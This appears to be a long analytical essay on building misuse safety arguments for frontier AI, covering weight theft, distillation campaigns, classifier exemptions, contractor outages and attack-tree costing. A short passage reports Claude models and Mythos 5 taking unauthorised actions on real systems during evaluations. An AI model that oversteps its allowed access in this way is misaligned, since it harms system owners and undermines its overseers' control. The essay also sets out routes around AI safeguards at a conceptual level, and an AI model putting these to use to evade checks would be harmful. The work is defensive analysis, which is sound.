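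The extra danger from a leaked model falls as open-weight models improve. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models were about six to twelve months behind closed ones. By July 2026, Import AI's *Open vs closed gaps; Kimi K3; Demis’ big policy plan* described a shrinking gap in hacking ability and quoted the UK AI Security Institute's warning that defenders had only "a short window to prepare".

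That month the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). For comparison, they ran closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which is close to how a thief would run them. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the best of these achieved the hardest result on an average of 20 of 41 hacking tasks. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal whom the closed services turn away can therefore use K3 for free, and would gain from stealing a closed model only what it can do beyond K3. A misuse argument needs a new measurement of that difference for each new model, because a developer may release one that is ahead of the free models at any time.

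### How much a state gains for itself

There is a serious case that theft by a state matters little to most misuse arguments. States that want a known biological or chemical weapon can already employ experts, build laboratories and test their work. They may lack materials or fear retaliation, but a stolen model solves neither problem. They would be more likely to use the model to help their companies, armed forces or AI research.

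The conclusion depends on the harm, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a state laboratory has a 90% chance of making a known pathogen without the model and 92% with it, a gain of two percentage points. A small group might go from 2% to 12%, a gain of ten points. For a new kind of pathogen, the state might go from 5% to 20%, a gain of 15 points. The state is the stronger attacker throughout, but it gains less than the small group on the known pathogen. Its gain on the new pathogen is the largest of the three.

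The reply therefore works best for known weapons, provided the state keeps its copy of the model to itself. If the state passes it on, the group's ten points matter more than the state's two.

The reply fails for new weapons, because well-resourced programmes are the main threat there. Anthropic notes credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, although international agreements ban them. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give such programmes substantial help. In one trial, experts who used the model to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus made 5.6 critical errors on average. Other experts found that it helped them research quickly and broadly but could not consistently produce new ideas. Anthropic called the risk low but very uncertain.

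Stealing the weights may not help an attacker design a new weapon much more than using the hosted model would. As of February, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to all the research uses that might help with such a design, partly because blocking them could hold back useful biology. Where the hosted model already answers a question, a thief gains mainly secrecy and the freedom to fine-tune. If Anthropic later blocks those uses for customers, a thief will gain more.

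The reply is also weak for cyberattacks. A state hacking unit has skilled people but never enough of them, and it could run many copies of a stolen model against many targets without any developer monitoring them. This would let the unit carry out more operations, and faster, so considering only whether the state could have carried out a single attack without the model would miss most of the gain.

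If a stolen model can automate AI research, its more likely use is to do that research, which is itself the harm. Anthropic warns that AI able to automate research could upset the balance of power between nations. A state that steals such a model can use it to develop the next one, and may pull ahead of countries that are trying to develop AI more carefully. An argument that claims to cover all catastrophic misuse has to address this risk, though one limited to biological weapons can leave it out.

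## Accounting for routes between ordinary use and theft

An attacker can get much of what a model can do without jailbreaking it or copying its weights. They can train another model on its answers (distillation), use an account with fewer safeguards, take a job that comes with such an account, or steal the know-how to build a similar model. A misuse argument that covers only jailbreaks and weight theft misses these routes. Anthropic's February 2026 list of eight ways to get sustained help includes misusing a customer's exemption from the classifiers. The seven ways Anthropic published do not include distillation or stolen know-how.

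Somebody at the developer has to be responsible for each route. If the attacker sends requests to a model the developer hosts, the route belongs under API safeguards, even if the attacker uses a stolen account. If the attacker takes something from the developer's own files or staff, it belongs under security. Some routes need both the safeguards team and the security team, and these are easy to miss because each team may assume the other has covered them.

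### Large-scale distillation

The most prominent accusations of distillation come from three US agencies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, in millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the core of the companies' AI development.

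The companies allegedly sent their requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and aggregators, which resell access to many models and hide the user's identity. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that get around the American developers' regional restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. When a developer blocked one channel, the companies' software switched to another.

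The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research method. They object to the scale of these campaigns, the hidden identities and the violations of the terms of use.

The advisory dates DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This inconsistency does not undermine the general accusation, but a misuse argument should not rely on the advisory for exact dates.

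In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic attributes about 190 million exchanges with Claude between March and July 2026 to five Chinese companies. Alibaba accounts for 151 million of these, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accuses seven companies in all, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not among the agencies' six. Anthropic competes with all seven, so it has an interest in accusing them, but it also has the server records.

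These cases show that some API safeguards do little against an organised buyer. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Banning accounts also cannot stop a company from buying existing transcripts. SenseTime bought some of its training data from vendors, who got it from intermediaries that logged other people's conversations with Claude.

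Moonshot reportedly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests. An identity check on those accounts would have revealed nothing about the people who wrote the requests. The classifiers could still screen every request, so a misuse argument should allow for cases where one of these safeguards works and the other doesn't.

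### What a distilled model inherits

For a misuse argument, the crucial question is whether a model trained on another model's answers gains dangerous abilities that the original refuses to show. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues tested this with hazardous chemistry. They asked a safeguarded model harmless questions about neighbouring subjects and used its answers to fine-tune an open-weight model. The safeguards did not block the questions because nobody could cause harm directly with the answers.

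They measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

share recovered = (student after − student before) ÷ (unrestricted teacher − student before)

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and the unrestricted teacher. For example, if the open-weight model scored 20 before training and the teacher scored 70 without restrictions, the open-weight model would score about 40 after training. The share grew when the teacher was more capable and when the researchers used more of its answers. So a developer that releases a stronger model can increase the danger from other companies' models, even if its own classifiers work perfectly.

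Anthropic similarly reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which the distilled model can apply to subjects the distiller never asked about. The frontier model's safeguards do not transfer to the distilled model.

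The 40% figure comes from one area of chemistry, and more than half the gap remains. It is good evidence that filtering harmful answers does not fully contain a model's abilities, but applying the same percentage to biology or hacking would require a new test.

Distillation can also spread a model's abilities to third parties without anyone stealing its weights. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. It is unclear how much of K3's ability came from Fable. But if some of it did, a lone novice can download K3 and use that ability without knowing how to distil a model.

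A funded group with a few machine learning engineers could carry out distillation itself, as a large company could, by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model as Kaunismaa and colleagues did. Anthropic's definition of a "distillation attack", which Mowshowitz quotes from the August 2026 report, requires the distiller to get around controls such as regional restrictions. A group that paid for access under its members' real names in a permitted country might never do that, so it could fall outside the definition.

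Distillation belongs under API safeguards, but the developer has to look for patterns across many harmless requests as well as use the usual classifiers for harmful content. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would also mislead any honest customer the developer wrongly suspected. Anthropic uses classifiers designed to detect extraction, and it now shows summaries of Claude's reasoning, which are less useful for training than the full text.

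Classifiers for dangerous subjects still help when a distiller wants a model's abilities in those subjects. Z.AI tried to distill Fable's hacking abilities and gave up when the safeguards degraded its attacks. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. An argument about the newest model therefore also has to account for older models that are nearly as capable and less protected.

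The writer has to decide whether help from a student model counts as help from the developer's model. If the claim covers only the hosted model's answers, distillation falls outside it, and the writer should state that. If the claim covers everything the deployment contributes to, the writer has to estimate how much the student gained from the deployment.

### Users who are exempt from the classifiers

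Some customers need answers that the classifiers would block, such as researchers who work on vaccines. Anthropic vets these customers by hand and lets them use its models without the real-time classifiers. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic described three groups:

- a large life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions
- users of Claude Gov, a government version that runs on Amazon's networks for Secret and Top Secret work
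- a few hundred other people.

Claude Gov has no fixed limit on exempt users. Anthropic is willing to serve as many authorised people as capacity allows, and notes that millions of people hold US security clearances. Authorised users can reach the model only from isolated networks at approved locations.

An exempt user still faces the model's trained refusals, but these are weak protection. Anthropic says many publicly known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most current models when no classifiers protect them. Someone with an exempt key (the password that a customer's software uses to reach the API) might therefore need only a jailbreak found online to misuse the model.

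An employee of an exempt customer could use this route because they already have access. An outsider could steal a key from the customer, whose security may be much weaker than the developer's. In the threat report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI keys through their victims' software suppliers and used one for about three weeks. There is no sign that the key was exempt, but three weeks at five answers a day is 105 answers, about as many as the attacker in the earlier uplift example needed.

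A small risk per user can also add up. Suppose each of 10,000 exempt users has a one in 100,000 chance each year of misusing their access or losing their key to an attacker. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%. The real figure could be higher or lower, but the total risk grows with the number of exempt users, so a developer needs to limit the number of exemptions as well as check each user.

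Anthropic tightened its process for granting exemptions in November 2025. It began to exempt individual employees of large organisations instead of whole organisations, and to consider whether a customer's work could itself increase the risk of harm. It also monitors how trusted customers use the model and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys on the dark web. In February it judged misuse of an exemption unlikely but "not implausible", and expected to grant more exemptions over time.

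A misuse argument should cover exemptions under API safeguards, because the developer can see exempt customers' requests and cancel their access. It should also include evidence about how these customers protect their keys. If red-teamers tested only ordinary accounts, their results provide little evidence about exempt ones.

### Contractors and internal traffic

Besides granting exemptions deliberately, a developer can leave the classifiers off by mistake. Anthropic disclosed two such failures in August 2026, both involving people hired by other companies.

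The larger one affected platforms where contractors rate and converse with models to produce training data. Constantin reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological classifiers on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. It also switched off the logging of flagged traffic, so finding dangerous conversations later would require searching the raw transcripts. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced the 133 million exchanges.

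Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer. This route required no hacking skill, and the attacker would have earned a wage.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

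This is real evidence, but it is weakest for red-teamers, among whom an attacker would be most likely to hide. Their job is to ask dangerous questions, so a malicious transcript would look like ordinary work. If none of the 30 sampled transcripts showed misuse, as many as about 34 of the 378 could still contain it, at the usual 95% confidence level. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 to detect dangerous conversations.

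Anthropic thinks the failure is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their shortness is less reassuring when one person had many of them. The average contractor produced about 2,660 exchanges, although most were presumably ordinary assigned work.

The failure also shows how a misuse argument can go wrong when it omits an endpoint (an address where people or software can send requests to a model). In February, Anthropic wrote that it expected classifier outages to be rare. By then, the classifiers had been off for contractors for about nine months, but Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a place where misuse could happen. It now says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist.

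In the second failure, contractors at data-labelling companies misused an access key to use models outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic learned about the access from an outside tip, though it then shut it off within 90 minutes.

Constantin says nobody took weights, reached customer data or broke into Anthropic's core networks. Mowshowitz agrees that biological misuse was unlikely but is more worried about distillation. Someone with this key could have collected answers from one of Anthropic's best models without its biological classifiers. Anthropic says it has not seen distillation attempts against Mythos Preview.

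*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco) also describes unauthorised access to Mythos through a vendor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident extended beyond the vendor's system. The two reports may describe the same incident, but a reviewer should check with Anthropic before counting them as one.

Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were off. Unfiltered access through a contractor therefore matters for the funded group and the state-backed team as well as for the novice. A state could place an employee with a labelling company much more easily than with the team that handles the weights.

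Contractor access belongs mainly under API safeguards, because the developer can run classifiers and keep logs for contractors as it does for customers. The security team has to protect the keys and check the vendors' hiring. Neither failure would have counted as weight theft, and getting past the biological classifiers required no jailbreak, so a developer using a two-part argument could have reported success on both parts.

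### Stolen know-how

An attacker who wants a similar model can also steal the methods for building one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods "algorithmic insights" and identify 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Insights are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads, rather than stored in a single file that can be protected, as weights are. A thief can sometimes get one from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

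Defences that rely on the size of the weights do little to stop the theft of insights. A cap on outgoing data that would delay theft of the weights for months would let a page of notes through in a fraction of a second. Insights can also appear in ordinary business records, such as the meeting transcripts and Slack messages that Cathedral gained access to at Anthropic.

The RAND researchers propose five insight security levels (ISLs), matched to the same five grades of attacker as the levels for weights:

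| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security and established company practices; access only for people who need it |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of insights, separation between projects, insider-risk controls, divided networks, checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, separated supply chains, limits on remote work, travel and communication |

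The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means that few people or systems hold a complete insight. This can slow research, because researchers often make progress by discussing their work with colleagues on other projects. Some measures at the top levels might take years of preparation and need government support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which insights deserve which level, leaving the developer to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the burden of protecting it.

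Stolen know-how about training models is useful mainly to states and rival AI companies, because using it still takes data, computing and engineers. A lone novice could do nothing with it. It also complements distillation, since a rival that knows how to train a model can use harvested answers as training data.

Theft of research methods belongs entirely under security. An argument that one hosted model will not help people make known biological weapons can омit this route if it is explicitly limited to exclude it. An argument that covers harm from faster AI research has to address it, because stolen methods could speed up that research even if nobody steals the weights.

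### Listing every copy and every unfiltered endpoint

To find the remaining gaps, the writer can list every place that holds a usable copy of the model and every endpoint where some of the usual safeguards are off. Building the list from technical records is safer than relying on memory. The records should cover every server that has held weights, every key that can reach a model, and every setting that can turn off a classifier or a log.

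Testing helps, but only for places on the list. In February, Anthropic said it regularly sent the same prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform to check that each blocked the same content. A test with ordinary customer traffic would not have revealed the contractor failure, because the contractor's traffic carried a special setting. Anthropic also did not mention Microsoft's cloud when describing these tests, although its models are available there. A reviewer should ask why, though there may be a good reason. For example, Microsoft may pass the requests to servers that Anthropic already tests.

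Evaluator access is another easily missed route. Evaluators often need a model without safeguards to measure what it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, deliberately run without cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Someone had misconfigured an outside evaluator's test environment, which gave the models internet access. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was intentionally given internet access and took unauthorised actions online. No human attacker was involved in these incidents, but an intruder who entered such an environment would find a model already running without cyber safeguards.

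Some places hold both a copy of the weights and an unfiltered endpoint. Claude Gov, for example, runs on isolated networks, so the weights presumably must be there too. Closely related models can also have different safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the same final model, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's August report. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that some of Anthropic's defences applied only to Fable 5 in mid-July, and Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public. The list should therefore have an entry for each endpoint, even when two endpoints run nearly the same model.

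The checklist below uses Anthropic's arrangements where they are public and adds places that any developer is likely to have.

| Place | What an attacker could find | What to check | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's customer service | Weights; filtered endpoint | Which settings turn off classifiers or logs | Both |
| Cloud partners | Weights; filtered endpoint | Whether safeguards match the developer's own; which partner staff can reach the weights | Both |
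| Resellers and proxies | Endpoint with hidden users; saved transcripts | Who the real users are; signs of distillation | API safeguards |
| Training systems and backups | Current, old and unfinished weights | Whether every copy has an owner and a deletion date | Security |
| Test versions with refusals removed | Weights that need no further alteration | How many exist, and who can copy them | Security |
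| Staff tools | Endpoint that may have fewer filters | Whether logs cover all staff and AI agents | Both |
| Contractors and labelling vendors | Endpoint that may have fewer filters | Vetting, logging, and limits on each key | Both |
| Exempt customers | Endpoint without biological classifiers | Named users, key security, and whether access expires | API safeguards, with the customer's security |
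| Models closed to the general public | Endpoint that may have fewer safeguards | Who has access, and which subjects the classifiers cover | API safeguards |
| Government deployments | Probably weights; endpoint without classifiers | Who reads the logs, and who can remove the weights | Both, with the government |
| Outside evaluators | Endpoint without some safeguards; sometimes weights | Internet access, staff access, and the end date | Both, with the evaluator |
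| Bug bounty accounts | Separate endpoint for finding jailbreaks | Whether classifiers and monitoring stay on | API safeguards |
| Fine-tuning service | Customers' altered models | Who can switch off the screening of training examples | API safeguards |
| Copies of the classifiers | A way to practise jailbreaks without risking a ban | Whether they have protection like that of the main weights | Security |

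## Combining the routes in an attack tree

To show which attackers a misuse argument covers, the writer has to list the copies and endpoints and then work out which classes of attacker could complete at least one route. An attack tree is one way to do this. It starts from the attacker's goal and splits it into alternative routes and required steps, until each step is simple enough for someone to estimate its difficulty. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced the term, though engineers already used similar diagrams, called fault trees, to study how systems fail. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2006) later gave the method exact definitions.

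### How costs move up the tree

Schneier uses the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Any one of these is enough, so the tree joins them with OR. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it, so the tree joins these two steps with AND.

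The analyst estimates the cost of each step at the bottom of the tree and then works upwards:

cost of an OR = cost of its cheapest branch

cost of an AND = sum of the costs of its steps

The figure at the top of the tree is the cost of the cheapest complete attack. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker could hire thugs to threaten that person instead.

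Mauw and Oostdijk treat an attack tree as a list of complete attacks, each with all its steps. Two trees that produce the same list are equivalent, even if they look different. If a safeguards team and a security team draw different trees, a reviewer can compare their lists.

Mauw and Oostdijk also set out when it is valid to work upwards from the bottom. The main condition is that a required step has the same effect whether the analyst adds it before or after choosing between alternatives. Attack costs meet this condition:

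x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

The calculated cost of defending against the attacks in a tree can depend on the method used. Suppose a theft needs a corrupt employee and one of two ways to get the files out. Stopping corrupt employees would cost the developer $3m, and closing each exit would cost $2m. Working up the tree gives $3m, because stopping the employees is cheaper than closing both exits. But if the developer lists the two complete attacks and adds up the cheapest defence against each, the total is $4m. Comparing whole defence plans is safer than pricing a defence against each attack separately.

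### From routes to adversary classes

Let H be the set of adversary classes that the developer stops on the hosted route, and W the set that it keeps from the weights. An attacker needs only one open route, so the argument covers at most the classes in both sets:

H ∩ W

With more than two routes, the writer keeps only the classes in every route's set. Adding a route can shrink the result but never enlarge it. If a developer stops the lone novice and the funded group on both main routes, then finds that the group could distil the model, only the novice remains in the result.

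The formula includes "at most" because H and W describe each class acting alone. A class in both sets could still get a stolen copy from someone else or use a route nobody has listed.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The attacker's goal is sustained, unrestricted help from one model:

- **Get unrestricted help (OR): $1.5m**
  - **Use the hosted model (OR): $1.5m**
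    - Find or buy a jailbreak: $2m
    - Abuse a customer's exemption from the classifiers: $1.5m
  - **Use a stolen copy (AND): $20m**
    - Steal the weights: $18m
    - Run the copy: $2m

The lone novice has $50,000, the funded group $1m, the state-backed team $50m and the top state's priority operation $1bn. These budgets cover the whole attempt, so the state-backed team has more than the $10m that RAND allows for an OC4 theft.

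The cheapest attack costs $1.5m, which neither the novice nor the group can afford. Both state classes can afford every route. H, W and H ∩ W therefore all contain the novice and the group.

Suppose the developer improves its classifiers and vetting so much that both hosted routes cost $100m. The state-backed team cannot afford that, so H gains a class. But the team can still steal and run the model for $20m. The table shows the results of different investments.

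| Defences | Hosted route | Theft route | Cheapest attack | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.5m | $20m | $1.5m | Novice, funded group |
| Better API safeguards | $100m | $20m | $20m | Novice, funded group |
| Better weight security | $1.5m | $100m | $1.5m | Novice, funded group |
| Both | $100m | $100m | $100m | Novice, funded group, state-backed team |

The better API safeguards raise the price of the cheapest attack from $1.5m to $20m, so they would stop a gang with $5m, but they do not stop any more of the four attacker classes that the writer chose. A list of the classes stopped would not show this improvement, so it helps to report the price as well.

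The funded group's budget is only $500,000 below the estimated price of abusing an exemption. If the true price is a third lower than the estimate, the group can afford the attack and the argument covers only the novice.

Adding the costs of required steps also rules out attackers who could afford any one step but not the whole route. An attacker with $19m, for example, could afford the theft or the computing, but not both.

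### Where the costs could come from

The best starting point for the hosted route is the red-teaming that Clymer and colleagues describe, which measures how long people take to get around the safeguards. The developer can convert this time into a cost by multiplying it by an hourly wage. At $100 an hour, a $2m jailbreak represents 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work by one person. Red-teamers cannot legally test every way around the identity checks, so Clymer and colleagues suggest using expert judgement for the illegal ones. Bribing a customer's employee would also call for expert judgement.

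Bug bounties provide a second check. As of February 2026, Anthropic paid up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were taking part. If participants regularly find good jailbreaks for that reward, a reviewer should not accept an estimate of $2m. A criminal might have to pay more than the bounty, because most of the jailbreaks Anthropic found seemed to weaken the model and the seller would have to keep the method secret.

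A bounty also works best against buyers with little money. A novice with $50,000 can barely outbid Anthropic, while a state could offer $2m. Anthropic acknowledges that its programme could become less effective if jailbreaks are worth more than it pays. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper goes further and buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

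Stealing the weights has no similar market price, so the $18m in the example would have to come from expert estimates and tests of the developer's security. A reviewer should expect the figure to have a wide range.

### How a state's theft affects the argument about novices

The argument in the worked example does not cover the two state classes. They still matter, because a copy of the weights they steal could reach the novice and the funded group through secondary spread.

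Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a state steals the weights, and a 5% chance that the stolen copy then leaks to the public. The yearly chance of both is:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

In a year when this happens, the weak classes get a copy without paying the $18m. They may not need the $2m for running it either, since someone with a ready-made copy might need only the $2,560 of rented computing calculated earlier.

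The developer can still argue that novices are unlikely to get unrestricted help, but the argument now depends on how likely states are to steal the weights and then lose control of them. Leaving states out of the security target does not make that probability zero.

Whether 0.5% is small depends on the harm. Suppose novices with an unguarded copy would cause 100 units of expected harm a year, and the developer's threshold is one unit a year. The chance of a leak contributes 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 units in the first year, which is half the threshold, even if the hosted model is perfectly safe.

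The risk also grows over time. If a copy can leak only in the year of its theft, the chance of at least one leak in five years is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. But a state that keeps a copy can lose it later. If the copy has a 5% chance of leaking in the year of the theft and each year after, the five-year chance is about 6%, counting only the first theft. A writer who estimates a leak probability therefore has to say what period it covers.

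### When multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer

A tree can carry probabilities instead of costs. If two events have probabilities p and q and are independent, meaning that one happening does not change the chance of the other:

P(both) = p × q

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Assuming that the hosted route and the theft route are independent makes little difference if each has a 10% chance of letting a certain class of attacker through in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 19% if they are independent. Otherwise it could be anywhere from 10%, if both always let the class through in the same years, to 20%, if they never do.

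Whether failures are independent matters much more for required steps. Suppose a thief has to get past two layers of security, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the layers fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. If they always fail together, both fail 10% of the time, so the second layer adds no protection.

A bribed insider is one way this can happen. Suppose the attacker has a 5% chance of recruiting an engineer who can switch off both layers, and the rest of each layer's 10% failure rate comes from unrelated flaws. Both layers then fail about 5.3% of the time, more than five times the 1% expected if they failed independently.

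The same insider can also make the tree overstate the cost of an attack. Suppose the $18m theft includes two $4m bribes, one for access to the weights and one for silencing the alarm on outgoing data. If one engineer can do both jobs for a single bribe, the theft costs $14m. Mauw and Oostdijk allow the same step to appear in several places in a tree, but they count its cost each time an attack uses it, so the writer has to correct the total by hand when one payment is enough.

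Shared causes are easy to overlook when different teams build different parts of the tree. Schneier considers it an advantage that an analyst can reuse someone else's tree and needs only the value at the top. But if the safeguards team and the security team each share only that number, nobody may notice that an administrator with broad powers could defeat both sets of defences. Along with their numbers, the teams should exchange lists of the people, suppliers and systems they depend on.

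The leak calculation has a similar problem, because the 5% has to be the chance of a leak from the states that actually steal the weights. Suppose one state has an 8% chance of stealing them and a 10% chance of leaking what it steals, while another has a 2% chance of stealing them and never leaks. The average leak probability is still 5%, but the yearly chance of a leaked copy is 0.08 × 0.10, or 0.8%, instead of the 0.5% calculated from the average.

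Anthropic's August 2026 estimate for new biological or chemical weapons shows how uncertain a product of several guesses can be. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given actor attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. The product for each actor ranges from one in 200,000 to one in 500, a 400-fold difference.

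Mowshowitz thinks even the high figures may be too low and distrusts arguments that multiply several unlikely steps. In his view, an actor who could often succeed would be much more likely to try. If so, the first two probabilities rise together as AI improves, and a writer who updates only the chance of success will underestimate the risk.

### Anthropic's eight threat variants as a tree

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed eight ways for someone to get sustained help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. It called these threat variants and published seven of them. The variants are alternatives, so they fit under one OR node in an attack tree, although Anthropic did not draw one.

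| Variant | What has to happen | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public jailbreak | The attacker finds a highly effective universal jailbreak online while it still works | The most likely variant, but such jailbreaks are rare |
| 2. Private jailbreak, own work | The attacker discovers one that leaves the model capable | Plausible, but testers find few, and most weaken the model |
| 3. Private jailbreak from someone else | Someone finds one, keeps it from Anthropic, and passes it to the attacker | Unlikely |
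| 4. Exemption | The attacker becomes a trusted customer, or takes over the access of one | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| 5. Theft for private use | The attacker steals the weights and runs them | Very challenging for most attackers |
| 6. Theft and wide release | A thief steals the weights and releases an unguarded version that stays up, and the attacker uses it | Unlikely |
| 7. Redacted | Unknown | Unknown |
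| 8. Harmless-looking questions | The attacker pieces together help from answers on neighbouring subjects | Unlikely, because the classifiers limit this |

The tree shows what evidence each judgement needs. For public jailbreaks, the judgement depends mainly on how much of the time one is available. Anthropic had earlier expected this to be at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 90-day project, that would give a patient attacker 9 to 18 days of access, enough for 100 answers at 12 a day. In February, Anthropic said it had seen no such jailbreak in more than six months, much better than its forecast. But it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that its own testers found.

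Variant 3 is an AND node, so several steps must all succeed, which is why Anthropic thinks it unlikely. The sale has to stay secret from every buyer who might claim the bounty, and the attacker has to accept the risk of getting caught while buying. These steps are related, though, because a seller who deals with only a few trusted buyers makes exposure less likely at every stage.

Anthropic's judgements on variants 5 and 6 rely on its weight security, so they cannot be stronger than the security target, which excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. These exclusions affect the two variants differently.

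In variant 5, the thief is also the person who wants the weapon. If the argument concerns only individuals and small teams without state backing, excluding states from the security target doesn't weaken it here, but excluding sophisticated insiders does, because an insider is an individual. For example, the argument would concern an engineer with access to the weights who wanted to cause mass harm, or who joined a small group that did, but the security target would not cover that engineer.

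In variant 6, one person steals the weights and another uses them. The thief could be a state or an insider even when the user is a novice. Anthropic's evidence about novices and ordinary criminals is of little use in assessing the theft, because the attackers most able to steal the weights are outside the target. The argument then relies on the claim that the thief would be unlikely to release the model widely without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. That claim is a judgement about the thief's motives and Anthropic's response, not about weight security.

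Anthropic concluded in February that it had made a strong enough case about individuals and small teams, covering both its products and the theft of weights. The case is stronger for attackers who would have to steal the weights themselves than for those who might receive weights that someone else stole. To make the case as strong for the second group, Anthropic would need an estimate, like the invented 0.5% above, of how likely an excluded attacker is to steal the weights and let them spread.

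The tree also needs updating as models improve. In February, Anthropic was highly uncertain whether its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It later decided to treat Claude Opus 5 as having that ability, and applied the same ASL-3 protections it had used for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. A thief may now gain more from stealing the weights, even if theft is no easier.

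### One price does not fit every attacker

The worked example gives each step a single cost, but different attackers would pay different amounts. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a discussion of attack trees for server security, bases its costs on an attacker who hires other people to do the work. Time may be a better measure for an attacker who is already a skilled hacker.

A state with hacking tools and an agent in place might pay much less to steal the weights than a gang starting from nothing. In the last row of the worked example, the theft route costs $100m, which is more than the state-backed team's $50m. But if $100m is what an outsider would pay and the team could do it for $30m, the team has enough money and the argument does not cover that team. For an engineer who already has access to the weights, the cost in money might be close to zero, and the main deterrent would be the risk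 of prison.

The writer therefore needs a set of costs for each class. If c(k, a) is what class k would pay for complete attack a, and B(k) is its budget, then money alone stops the class only if:

c(k, a) > B(k) for every attack a

Skill has to be calculated separately. To find the minimum skill an attack requires, Mauw and Oostdijk take the highest requirement among steps joined by an AND and the lowest among alternatives joined by an OR. A group that has to hack a server and then run a large model therefore needs enough skill for the harder task. This method works for one kind of skill at a time, so hacking and biology require separate figures.

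The writer has to check each complete attack against all of a class's attributes at once, because the lowest cost and the lowest skill may belong to different attacks. Suppose the weights can be stolen either through a $2m operation that only OC4 hackers can carry out or through a $15m bribe that an OC2 attacker could arrange. Calculated separately, the lowest cost is $2m and the lowest skill is OC2. An OC3 gang with $5m exceeds both, but it can't carry out either theft because it lacks the skill for the first and the money for the second.

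A writer can also remove branches that an attacker would consider too risky. Schneier notes that organised criminals may accept prison and terrorists may accept death, while bored graduate students usually will not try bribery or blackmail. A writer should be careful with this reason, because it is much easier to misjudge what people would do than what they can afford.

### Missing branches make the answer too favourable

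An OR node costs as much as its cheapest route, so adding a route can lower the cost but never raise it. A tree that omits routes therefore either gives the right cost or overstates it in the developer's favour.

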